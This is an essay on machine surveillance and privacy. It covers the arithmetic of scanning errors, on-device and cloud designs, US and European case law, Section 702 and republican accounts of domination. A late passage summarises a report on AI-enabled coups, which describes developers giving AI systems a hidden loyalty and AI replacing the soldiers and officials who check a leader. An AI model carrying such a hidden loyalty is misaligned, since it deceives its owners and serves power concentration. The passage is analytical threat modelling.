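A program that only looks for copies of known images might reach the low rates at the bottom of the table, but those rates will be much harder to reach for one that has to judge whether a message is a threat or a joke.

Detecting more criminal messages does not reduce the number of innocent messages that staff read. If the software caught every criminal message, it would raise 100 more correct flags, but the number of wrong flags would stay the same. If criminal messages were 100 times as common, about one flag in 12 would be correct, but staff would still read a million innocent messages a day. An operator that reports only the share of flags that were correct could therefore show a great improvement even though staff read just as many innocent messages as before.

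### When an AI reviews the flags

A language model could now do much of the reviewers' work. Suppose one rereads every flagged message and passes on 95% of the criminal ones and 1% of the innocent ones. Reviewers would then receive 855 criminal messages and about 10,000 innocent ones. Twenty-two people could read them all, and about one in 13 would be criminal.

On the access account this is a great gain, because 990,000 innocent messages a day no longer reach a person. Kerr, who thinks that a machine can diminish privacy without being conscious, would see less of a gain, because the model analyzes those messages more closely than a keyword filter does and can infer more about their senders.

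The calculation also assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes. They would probably share many, since both could flag a joke about a bomb or a page of a thriller. If the model wrongly kept 20% of the innocent messages instead of 1%, 200,000 a day would still reach a person. The operator would need about 400 reviewers, and only one in 235 of the messages they read would be criminal.

Using a model to review flags also lets an operator search for more. Paying 2,000 reviewers is expensive, so the operator has a reason to keep the number of flags down. If a model discarded 99% of the wrong flags, the same 2,000 people could cope even if the first program flagged a tenth of all messages. The operator could use that capacity to look for minor offences.

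The operator could instead dismiss the reviewers and let the model decide. Then no human would see the data until somebody appealed. But the model would still wrongly flag 10,000 innocent messages a day, and their senders might lose their accounts or be reported to the police without anyone having checked. The operator would also lose employees who might object to an abusive search.

### Designs that limit human viewing

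The simplest way to keep staff from seeing data is never to collect it. Three models of Amazon's Echo once had an option to process spoken requests on the device, so the audio never went to Amazon's servers. Amazon removed the option on 28 March 2025, two weeks after telling the customers who used it, and moved them to a setting that deletes recordings after processing, according to The Washington Times (2025). Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that Amazon said it did this because its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud.

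Customers who had been protected by a technical barrier now had to rely on a promise. Outsiders can partly check such a barrier by watching what a device sends over the network, but they can't watch a company delete a file on its own servers. Even with on-device processing, the company still gets the words if the device sends a transcript instead of the audio. The manufacturer can also remove the barrier with an update, as Amazon's customers found.

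Some scanning systems allow human review only after several matches. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child abuse. The phone would compare each photo with digital fingerprints of those images, and encryption would prevent Apple from viewing any matches until an account had about 30. Employees would then check the matches before reporting anyone. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

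Thresholds are effective because random mistakes rarely pile up on one person. In the example of the billion messages, the average user gets about seven wrong flags a year. If these fell at random, the chance of any particular user getting 30 would be about one in four billion, so the service would almost never open an innocent user's account. In practice the flags would not be random, and a crime novelist or a nurse who discusses injuries might pass 30 within weeks. Thresholds also miss anyone who offends rarely, so they suit a search for people with large collections of illegal images much better than a search for a single bomb threat.

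Researchers soon extracted Apple's matching program from its software and produced unrelated pictures that the program treated as the same. Outsiders could therefore test the matching, but they could not check the list, because it came from images that are illegal to possess. Critics feared that governments would press Apple to add other material to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

Another approach is to show staff only summaries of what large numbers of people do. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A language model notes the topic and other features of each conversation with Claude, the company's AI assistant, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few people, and a model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify someone. Analysts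 see these descriptions instead of the conversations.

Anthropic can use Clio to learn that many people draft job applications with Claude, and no employee has to read the applications. But the conversations are still on the company's servers, where staff may read some for other reasons, such as a safety investigation. A description of the conversations can also expose a group without naming anyone in it. If a government learned that workers in a particular town were asking how to organise a strike, it could send police there. Anthropic published its method, so other researchers can build a similar system and test it, but they can't see what the company does with real conversations.

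Audit logs record which employee opened which file. They don't prevent anyone from looking, and they help only if someone reads them and acts on what they find. When Bloomberg's story appeared in April 2019, Amazon listed audits and strict limits on access among its safeguards for Alexa recordings. According to the FTC, about 15,000 employees at that time had access they didn't need, in breach of Amazon's policy. Customers could not have known, since companies rarely show them the logs. A company could fix this by telling people whenever an employee opens their data.

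Apple has gone further towards letting outsiders check. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software these servers run, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running a published version. Apple says that the servers keep nothing after answering and that its own staff can't see the data. Researchers can search the software for a hidden way in, although they still have to trust the hardware. The proof also covers only what happens on those servers, so a company that sends its customers' videos to a contractor could not use it to show who has watched them.

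## How the law treats machine observation

Legal rules on surveillance often depend on whether a person has looked at the data. American judges have mostly treated the harm to privacy as occurring when a person reviews the data, whereas European judges have found an interference with privacy as soon as software goes through it. The difference affects when officials need a warrant and whether people can complain if the software scanned their messages but did not flag them.

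### Information given to a company

The Fourth Amendment bans only unreasonable searches and seizures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for legislators, officials carry out a search if they physically intrude on a protected place to get information or violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search usually requires a warrant, which requires probable cause. If something doesn't count as a search, the amendment does little to stop officials from doing it to everybody.

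The Supreme Court held in 1928 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover telephone calls, which left them without its protection for decades. According to Tokson, the FBI alone recorded up to half a million conversations between 1941 and the mid-1960s. Tokson also reports that federal agents listened to lawyers talking to their clients and to several sitting Supreme Court justices, and that the FBI used what it knew of Martin Luther King's affairs to try to drive him to suicide.

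The Court changed its mind about phone calls in 1967, but it later developed the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily hand to someone else. It applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Police had asked a phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers a robbery suspect called. The suspect argued that he had given the numbers only to automatic switching equipment and that no operator had heard them. The Court answered that the equipment was the modern counterpart of an operator, and refused to decide differently "because the telephone company has decided to automate".

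Tokson rejects the comparison between a machine and a person. The third-party doctrine removes protection because somebody else already has the information, but an online service's employees usually never see it. He argues that people whose information reaches only automated systems have lost no privacy that the law should recognise, so they still have privacy for the Fourth Amendment to protect. His survey suggested that internet users agree.

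Tokson uses the premise that a computer can't invade privacy to protect citizens, while Posner used it to excuse the NSA's searches. The two arguments are compatible because Tokson's is about the provider's software and Posner's is about the government's. A judge who accepted both would require a warrant before an officer read an email that only Gmail's software had handled, but would let the government run its own software over the same email without one.

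Tokson's argument also depends on facts that users can't check. If an employee has listened to a customer's recording to improve the software, the customer would seem to lose protection for that recording, and she will never know which one it was. In *Smith*, the Court said it did not want "a crazy quilt of the Fourth Amendment" whose pattern depended on one company's billing practices, and the same objection applies if protection depends on a company's staffing practices. The law on hotel rooms offers a way to avoid this problem. Hotel guests let cleaners into their rooms, but the Court held in 1964 that the police still can't search a room just because the hotel clerk agrees. If guests keep their protection after a cleaner's visit, customers could keep theirs when an employee occasionally reviews a recording, and protection would no longer depend on the recipient being a machine.

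The Supreme Court has since limited the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, almost 13,000 points. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the records because they revealed so much about his life and because he hadn't really chosen to share them, since a phone generates them simply by operating. Its reasoning did not depend on whether a person had read them.

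It is still unclear how this applies to chatbots. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that no federal court appeared to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. Investigators seem to get warrants for some chats anyway, because of a 1986 statute on stored communications. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained one in a child exploitation case where they had only the suspect's online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators wanted data on the user who had entered them. To answer such a request, a company has to check many people's chats for a match, although the police learn about only one user.

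### Dogs that find only drugs

The Supreme Court's decisions on sniffer dogs come closest to addressing a search that exposes almost nothing. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents took a traveller's luggage at a New York airport and had a trained dog sniff it 90 minutes later. After the dog reacted to one bag, the agents got a warrant and found more than a kilogram of cocaine. The Court held that the sniff was not a search because it disclosed only whether the luggage contained narcotics. The traveller still won his case because the agents had kept his luggage too long.

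*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended the rule to cars. A state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while he wrote a warning, a second trooper walked a dog around the car. The dog reacted at the boot, where the troopers found marijuana. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband compromises no legitimate privacy interest. It contrasted this with a 2001 case in which it had ruled that agents conducted a search when they aimed a heat sensor at a house, because the sensor could also reveal lawful activities, such as somebody taking a bath.

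These decisions differ from the access account, under which Caballes lost some privacy when a trooper learned what was in his boot. The Court accepted that the trooper learned this but gave the loss no weight. Its reasoning depends on what the method reveals, whether or not the observer is human.

Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* because drug-sniffing dogs make mistakes. He cited a study in which dogs wrongly reacted between 12.5% and 60% of the time in artificial tests. After a false alarm, the officer sees everything in the boot, not only contraband.

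A program that compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images is probably the closest software equivalent of the drug-sniffing dog. It can report copies of those images without revealing anything else about a person's files. Under the reasoning of *Caballes*, the police might therefore be able to run such a program on everyone's files without a warrant, provided they could do so without intruding on anyone's property. The Court held in 2013 that bringing a dog onto a suspect's porch was a search, because the officers had no permission to be there for that purpose. Scanning everyone's files would go much further than *Caballes*, which involved one man's car at the roadside. The reasoning doesn't cover a language model that searches for terrorist plots, because messages about a plot are not contraband in themselves and the model will also pick out harmless ones.

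### Who has seen the file?

American courts disagree about what police may do after a company's software has matched a file. Federal law requires online companies to report the child abuse images they find but not to look for them, though many do. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private companies, so the dispute starts when an official opens the file.

The police rely on the private search doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, because the owner no longer had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The agents also tested a trace of the powder. The Court compared this test to the dog sniff in *Place* because it showed only whether the powder was cocaine.

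In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images that Luke Wilson attached to emails in his Gmail account. No Google employee looked at them. The company sent them in a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, with a code for images of a young child in a sexual act, and the centre passed the report to the police in San Diego. An agent opened the four files without a warrant, then described them in his application for a warrant to search Wilson's email account and home.

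The software had only found that two strings of characters were identical, but the agent saw the pictures themselves. From the code, he knew roughly what kind of image to expect, but he had to open the files to see what each showed. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that he had learned new and critical information and had needed a warrant. It threw out Wilson's federal conviction. The judges also rejected the argument that a Google employee must once have viewed copies of the same images to catalogue them, reasoning that a search of another person's files did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own.

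Other courts had gone the other way:

- **Fifth Circuit, *United States v. Reddick* (2018).** Microsoft's software matched files in Henry Reddick's online storage, and a detective opened them. The court held that the match had already ended Reddick's privacy in the files. Opening them only confirmed what they were, like the test on the powder in *Jacobsen*.
- **Sixth Circuit, *United States v. Miller* (2020).** Google's software matched two files in a Gmail account. The court accepted that such matching is very reliable, so the detective could be virtually certain that he would see only what a Google employee had seen when cataloguing the images.
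- **California Court of Appeal, *People v. Wilson* (2020).** This was Luke Wilson's separate prosecution by the state. The court considered the same four images and upheld the search.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which includes New York, agreed with the Ninth Circuit but upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith on the law as it seemed at the time.

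The decisions against Reddick and Miller treat an automated match as equivalent to a person looking at the file, contrary to the everyday intuition. The Ninth Circuit's decision fits both that intuition and the access account, since the agent was the first person to see Wilson's attachments. Here again, the claim that a machine hasn't really seen anything helps the suspect. Requiring a warrant also puts little practical burden on the police, because a reliable match should normally be enough to get one.

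The Sixth Circuit's reasoning will be harder to apply to newer software that predicts whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. No employee has ever seen a copy of such a file, so an officer can't be virtually certain of finding what someone has already seen.

### The database behind Section 702

The largest American programme to raise the question is foreign intelligence collection under Section 702 of FISA. Congress passed it in 2008 so that agencies could obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court instead approves the agencies' general procedures, usually once a year. The database also includes messages that Americans send to targets, and most of the controversy is about when officials may search it for Americans' communications.

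*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the Texas Law Review, examines the software that works on this database before anyone searches it. Under the agencies' rules, an analyst who types a query needs a foreign intelligence purpose, terms that are not too broad and a recorded reason based on facts. In 2023 the NSA's rules exempted "processing" from these requirements. Processing includes any machine-initiated action to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the raw data. It does not include showing information to a person, or using it for an investigation without a person seeing it.

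One classified NSA system automatically makes smaller datasets out of the larger pool. In 2024 the court also approved a CIA tool that mines new data as it arrives, although an analyst has to choose to use the tool and then type a query before it returns anything. The government has redacted most of the details, but the note's author thinks such tools probably resemble a modern search engine, which works in four steps:

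1. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The system stores these lists in an index.
3. When an analyst types a question, the model turns that into numbers too.
4. The system finds the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's, ranks them and shows the analyst the top results.

If this is right, software has already interpreted every message in the index before any analyst gives a reason for looking. The intelligence court held that this intrudes very little compared with human review and might even protect privacy. In its view, concerns arise when someone discloses or uses the information. But the court also worried about a program that puts an American on a no-fly list by itself, which the rules do not count as "processing".

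The note generalises this into a threshold of "human observability". Information inside an automated system becomes legally important only when it is shown to a person, such as an analyst, or leads to an action that people can observe, such as refusing someone a seat on a plane. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (not Ian Kerr, who wrote *Schrödinger's Robot*) had already argued that a digital search takes place when data is exposed to human observation. He left AI queries out of his analysis because the technology is a black box. According to the note, this opacity matters less if the law looks only at what goes in and what comes out.

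The author chose this threshold because it separates indexing from querying without requiring anyone to settle whether software can understand a message. It also explains why the no-fly list is troubling even though no official reads anything. When a search crosses the threshold, the courts should examine it and the agencies' rules on queries apply, but crossing it does not make the search unlawful. The author doubts that current AI could satisfy those rules on its own, since it would have to justify a search before seeing the data.

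The strongest objection to this threshold is that the important judgements may already be in the index. If the software has labelled thousands of people as likely organisers of protests, an analyst with a valid foreign intelligence reason can type one question and get twenty names. She must justify the question, but nobody had to justify the labels, which came from running the software on everyone. A ranking can also change who comes under investigation by moving a person from the fortieth page of results to the first, and nobody outside the agency can observe that. The courts therefore become involved only after the software has determined what the analyst will see.

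The author can reply that a label harms nobody until it is revealed, and that a court could then examine the labelling as part of the query. But the court would have to look at how the software reached its results, and the threshold was attractive partly because it let the court avoid doing so.

The same difficulty affects the reform that privacy advocates most want, a warrant requirement for searches of Section 702 data that use terms identifying Americans. The requirement would clearly cover an analyst who types an American's name, but it might not cover one who types a description and gets Americans in the results, which is easy to do with software that searches by meaning. According to the note, the debate in Congress has mostly addressed concerns more than a decade old.

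### Where Section 702 stands

Section 702 repealed itself automatically on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), although the author had also thought Congress unlikely to let it lapse. Collection has continued because existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The intelligence court reportedly issued a one-year authorisation in March, which ends on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

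In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled on 18 November. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. Many Democrats had dropped their support in the spring, after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist from the mortgage agency, to lead the intelligence community temporarily. They were evidently worried about who would control the software, since the software itself had not changed.

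### European courts

The European Court of Human Rights considers every stage of bulk interception an interference, including a machine's search. In *Big Brother Watch*, it used these stages to decide which safeguards a state needs. An authority independent of the government has to approve the interception at the start, and its approval should cover at least the categories of selectors that the software will use. Selectors tied to an identifiable person need separate approval inside the agency. Independent bodies have to supervise the process and review it afterwards.

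The court ruled against the British system because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not list categories of selectors, and analysts could use a person's email address as a selector without prior approval. But it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have good enough safeguards, so calling the first stage an interference means only that a state must justify it.

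The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about the machine stage. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered a French law that required phone and internet companies to run algorithms over their customers' connection data to detect signs of terrorism. Although the analysis initially identified nobody, the judges found a particularly serious interference because the software checked everyone's data, including that of people with no connection to terrorism. They allowed such analysis only when a state faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, only for a limited time, and only if a court or independent body can review it.

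The EU court also requires a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against someone. American cases on searches generally don't use human review this way. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the screening of air passengers, the judges noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. They also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. In these judgments, human review, which the access account treats as the point where privacy is lost, also protects people from the machine's mistakes.

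In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a police camera does not interfere with a driver's rights if it reads the number plate, finds no match and immediately deletes the record. In 2018 the court decided that it does, even though no person sees the plate. The judges reasoned that the police want to check every passing driver, and that a free society should let people travel without having to account for themselves at random. This reasoning concerns the relationship between citizens and the state, so it would still apply if the cameras never made a mistake.

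### Scanning private messages in the EU

The EU is now deciding how far online services may search private messages for child abuse. The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that critics call Chat Control. It originally included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can normally read. Negotiators have provisionally dropped that part, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the anoni.net community's summary of the talks. A temporary regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 already lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028.

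The negotiators disagree about what the software may look for and whose messages it may search. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. Some governments would allow searches only for known images. The European Parliament wants searches limited to known images and to specific users, with advance approval, reportedly from a judge.

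Finding known images requires only a match, so the search is similar to the dog's. To find grooming, a program has to interpret ordinary conversations between adults and children, most of them innocent, and its false positives would expose much more than an image. Supporters of broader detection answer that matching alone misses new victims. France and Hungary both treated grooming detection as a red line in the talks, and a coalition of child rights advocates has also asked for it.

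Opponents object to searching people who are not under suspicion, even if no employee reads most of the messages. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter opposing them. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, wrote on 2 December that the negotiators were supposed to finish on 8 December but had not agreed on important points. If they fail, the temporary regulation stays in force.

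### Ten messages out of millions

Suppose software reads every message sent in a country one day and shows an officer ten of them. How American law treats this depends on who runs the software and what it looks for, so the rows of this table differ on those two points.

| Approach | The software reads everyone's messages | The officer reads ten |
|---|---|---|
| Tokson (the provider runs the software) | No loss of privacy | Needs a warrant |
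| Fifth and Sixth Circuits (a provider matches known illegal images) | Not a government search | Needs no warrant |
| Second and Ninth Circuits (same case) | Not a government search | Needs a warrant |
| US intelligence court (Section 702 data) | Little intrusion | Needs a foreign intelligence reason, but no warrant |
| European Court of Human Rights (the state runs the software) | An interference that needs independent approval | A greater interference that needs more safeguards |
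| EU Court of Justice (the state orders the analysis) | A serious interference, allowed only against grave threats | Must check the result before anyone acts on it |

In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit took a different view from the intelligence court. It held that searching Section 702 data for information about an American is a separate Fourth Amendment event, which must be reasonable in its own right and may need a warrant. The note favors the intelligence court's view because the targeting rules limit the database to foreign intelligence, so an American's messages in it are likely to reveal much less than the contents of her phone.

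The approaches differ most over people whose messages the officer never sees. Under the American approaches, these people have hardly any grounds for complaint and would struggle to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had collected their communications. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without such proof, because the law's existence can itself affect everyone who might be under surveillance.

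The comparison changes if the software freezes ten bank accounts without showing the officer anything. Courts that object only when a person looks at the data would have no human reading to object to. The intelligence court's rules would still apply to Section 702 data, because the software used the information. The EU court would object both to the reading of everyone's messages and to freezing the accounts without a person first checking the ten results.

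## How acceptance could help concentrate power

A person can agree with everything its defenders say about privacy and still want to limit machine observation. Simpson and others who think the danger of surveillance lies in power worry that a small group could learn almost anything about everybody else, with nobody able to stop them. On this view, it makes little difference whether the group uses people or software to do the watching.

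Philosophers in the republican tradition, named for ancient Rome and not the American party, call this condition domination. It means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. Suppose a landlord can evict any tenant without giving a reason. He is kind and has never done it, but his tenants still put up with the damp and laugh at his jokes, because they could lose their homes if he came to dislike them. Republican philosophers think these tenants are not free, even though he leaves them alone, and that a kinder landlord wouldn't help. Requiring a court to approve each eviction would help, because the landlord could then remove a tenant who had stopped paying rent but not one who had annoyed him.

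In the republican view of freedom, people are unfree when someone holds unchecked power over them, so an agency that stores everyone's messages can threaten their freedom without ever misusing them. *How to be free when the state is watching* (Horňanová, 2024) compares this view with the liberal one and concludes that the republican view better explains how mass surveillance threatens freedom. Companies can also dominate people, as *Surveillance Capitalism or Information Republic?* (2022) discusses. Supporters of the republican view need not oppose all surveillance, since police who catch a violent gang also protect people from domination, but they want to know who can check the police.

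### Being able to look

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) examine the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them in ways that shape their behaviour, as online advertising does. They think the larger problem is the cumulative effect of all this recording, and they are sceptical of many of the usual complaints. For example, they don't think people have a natural right to control every harmless fact that a website records about their visit, since the website helped produce it.

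Benn and Lazar think people have authority over whether others may observe them, similar to their authority over their own bodies. Because of that bodily authority, it would be wrong for somebody to cut off a little of your hair while you slept, even if you never noticed and they did it to help other people. Macnish would answer that nobody has observed a person whose data is stored but unread. Benn and Lazar reply that you already lack authority over being observed if some person or group is able to observe you "without adequate limitation", where "able" means roughly that the attempt would probably succeed.

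On this test, what the software can do matters even while nobody is using it. A warehouse of unlabelled tapes gives an official little power over any particular citizen, because finding that person's conversations would take years. If the official can ask a language model to summarise what the citizen said last year, the same tapes give her a great deal of power, although no one has listened to them. Benn and Lazar similarly consider separate recordings less serious if nobody can combine them.

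They don't say what makes a limitation "adequate", and how well it protects people depends largely on that. A rule that the agency can waive leaves people dependent on the agency's goodwill, as a tenant may depend on a landlord's good nature. On the republican view, a limit is adequate if the people under observation, or someone independent acting for them, can enforce it.

Benn and Lazar's example of unchecked power is "God View", a display that showed the location of everyone using an Uber. The company's founder used to turn it on as a party trick. Software had collected the locations, and most passengers probably came to no harm. But the founder could see where they all were while his own location was hidden from them. Benn and Lazar object to this inequality as well as to the loss of freedom.

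### From comfort to control

The argument that public acceptance of surveillance by machines helps to concentrate power depends on a series of causal steps, some much better supported by evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People feel less discomfort when a machine watches | Mixed: better for personal trackers and home devices than for the police |
| People who feel less discomfort resist less | Weak: mostly what people say they would do |
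| Operators who meet less resistance monitor more people | Weak: examples of resistance working, but no study of acceptance |
| Wider use makes it cheaper to monitor each person | Good, although costs also fall for other reasons |
| Cheaper monitoring requires fewer people's cooperation | Good for watching, poor for acting on the results |
| Rulers who need fewer people face fewer checks | Fair: historical cases, and one large study of China |

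If each of the six steps in the table had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance of holding. But each step can happen to a greater or lesser degree, and a small group can also gain power in other ways, so the later steps could still happen even if an early one is unlikely.

Automation reassured smart speaker owners much more than it reassured British respondents asked about intelligence agencies, so any path from acceptance to concentrated power is more likely to start with home devices than with police surveillance. Home devices may be enough, because the state can obtain what companies collect. Benn and Lazar mention Ring doorbells, whose recordings went to police forces. They think there would be "massive uproar" if democratic states tried to install so much surveillance equipment, but people buy and install it themselves. Their prediction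 is plausible but untested. Buyers may also like doorbell cameras because they can use the cameras themselves, whether or not anyone else is watching.

There is little evidence on whether comfort with machine surveillance reduces resistance. The workplace experiments gave conflicting results on whether people resist human or machine monitoring more, and no participant had to decide whether to join a union, vote against a mayor or leave a real employer.

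The step from resistance to adoption is the weakest. None of the experiments and polls on machine watchers tracked whether governments or firms adopted them more widely where people accepted them more. Researchers could test this by asking residents of many towns about machine observation before the towns vote on buying a surveillance system, then checking whether towns with more relaxed residents were more likely to buy one. They would have to account for crime, party politics and how many residents had heard about the vote.

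Resistance sometimes stops a deployment. Apple gave up its plan to check photos for child abuse images after critics attacked it. In August 2025, Evanston, a city near Chicago, ended its contract for licence-plate cameras after a state audit found that the supplier had let federal border agents see data on Illinois drivers. These cases show that operators benefit when the public is comfortable with surveillance, but not that promising to use machines rather than people would have made the public comfortable.

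Operators may not need most people's acceptance. Benn and Lazar describe three choices for someone using an online service: share everything, share only the minimum that the service needs to function, or stay away. A company can train a predictive model on a sample of perhaps one person in five. Suppose 2,000 of a town's 10,000 residents share everything, and the model learns from them that certain browsing habits tend to go with depression. The company can then apply the model to the other residents who use the service, with only the details they can't avoid giving. Sharing the minimum gives these residents little protection, and they can avoid the predictions only by not using the service. Acceptance by a minority can therefore expose nearly everybody to guesses about them, though the company can't use the model to work out the contents of a letter it has never processed.

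Costs are much better documented, and it is already cheap to analyse video and unmask anonymous users. Wider adoption lowers the cost per person further because the operator develops the software once and runs it on everyone. But most of the fall in cost comes from progress in AI. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), computing professor David Bader said that profiling millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical". Progress in AI would have made it practical even without public acceptance.

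### The people a secret police needs

Weizenbaum suggested that governments did little surveillance because somebody had to listen to every call. East Germany shows how much labour a government needed to do more. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, and historians put the number of its unofficial informers at around 189,000. The population was about 16.4 million, so the Stasi had one full-time officer for every 180 people. Counting informers, about one person in 59 worked for the Stasi.

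A rough calculation shows what has changed. Suppose each of those 16.4 million people sent 20 messages a day of 30 words each.

- Words to read: 16.4 million × 20 × 30, or about 9.8 billion a day.
- One person's reading: 250 words a minute for eight hours, or 120,000 words a day.
- Readers needed: about 82,000.
- Cost with a language model that reads a million words for a dollar: about $9,800 a day.

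Reading everything by hand would have taken nearly as many people as the Stasi's entire full-time staff. Having software do it would cost about as much as running a small office. This calculation covers only reading, and people would still have to arrest, question and guard those the software flags. The evidence that software could replace staff is therefore good for watching people but poor for acting against them. A government that could read everyone's mail with a few hundred engineers would still need thousands of police officers to act on much of what it found.

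People who do this work can obstruct those they work for. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was among the sources for the New York Times report on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, the disclosure Posner was writing about in 2005. In 2004, senior officials in the same department had threatened to resign over part of the programme, and President Bush changed it. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. Others hesitate, as Harald Jäger did on the night of 9 November 1989. Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin crossing, faced a growing crowd and couldn't get clear orders from his superiors. He let the people through, opening the Wall.

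The number of employees matters especially for leaks, because one person can expose a secret programme. Suppose each employee who knows about the programme has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure that year is about 63% with 10,000 such employees and about 1% with 100. Over ten years, the chance is almost 100% with 10,000 and roughly 10% with 100. A small group is also easier to select for loyalty, which would lower the odds further. But each member of a small group probably knows more of the secret, so a single leak would reveal more.

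This check is easy to exaggerate. Very few of the Stasi's tens of thousands of officers leaked or refused anything over the decades it existed. Jäger had also served for many years before that night, and he gave way when the regime was already collapsing. Staff seem to restrain a government mainly when they believe it is breaking its own rules or expect it to fall. Automation probably removes a more valuable check in a democracy, where officials can appeal to laws and call newspapers, than in a settled dictatorship.

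In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument from surveillance to military and government work. They note that even dictators have relied on soldiers and civil servants. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and cyberattacks could take over that work and obey one leader. Developers could also give a system a loyalty hidden from its official owners, and a few senior people might keep the best systems for themselves. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen in an established democracy.

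This is a forecast about systems more capable than those in use, so it can't support the chain in the way a historical case can. Public comfort with machines also plays almost no role in it, since a coup does not need the public's acceptance in advance. Surveillance is relevant because it is one of the first jobs of government that software can largely take over.

### Face recognition and protest in China

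The best data on whether AI surveillance weakens a check on government come from China, where people can't vote the government out and protest is one of the few ways to pressure it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of local unrest with what local governments bought. The data covered 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

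"AI-tocracy" found that local governments in China bought more face recognition AI after unrest in their areas, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also encouraged innovation in the industry, which improved the technology that protects the regime.

These findings support the claim that cheaper monitoring leads to fewer checks on power better than anecdotes do, but they don't show how the software reduced protest. Police may have arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected to be recognised (a chilling effect). The findings also come from a state with a large police force ready to act on a match, so the same cameras might reduce protest less elsewhere.

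The study fits poorly with the earlier step in the argument, however, because Chinese local governments bought more surveillance after people had resisted the authorities. In a state that doesn't answer to voters, resistance may lead the government to watch people more closely, and acceptance may not matter. If comfort with machine watchers does help to concentrate power, it should matter most in democracies, where people who object can vote out a government or stop buying from a company. *State Capacity of Secret Surveillance*, a theoretical article in the Eastern Economic Journal, raises the related concern that greater surveillance capacity makes it harder for society to check authoritarian advances, even where civil society is thriving.

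### The cameras that people cut down

Cotton described in August 2026 how Americans have been destroying automatic licence-plate cameras from Flock, the best-known American supplier. The American Civil Liberties Union has called Flock a major threat to civil liberties. The cameras photograph each passing car, and software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. If machine watchers make people relax, these cameras should be a favourable case, because no officer watches the road and the law already requires drivers to display their plates.

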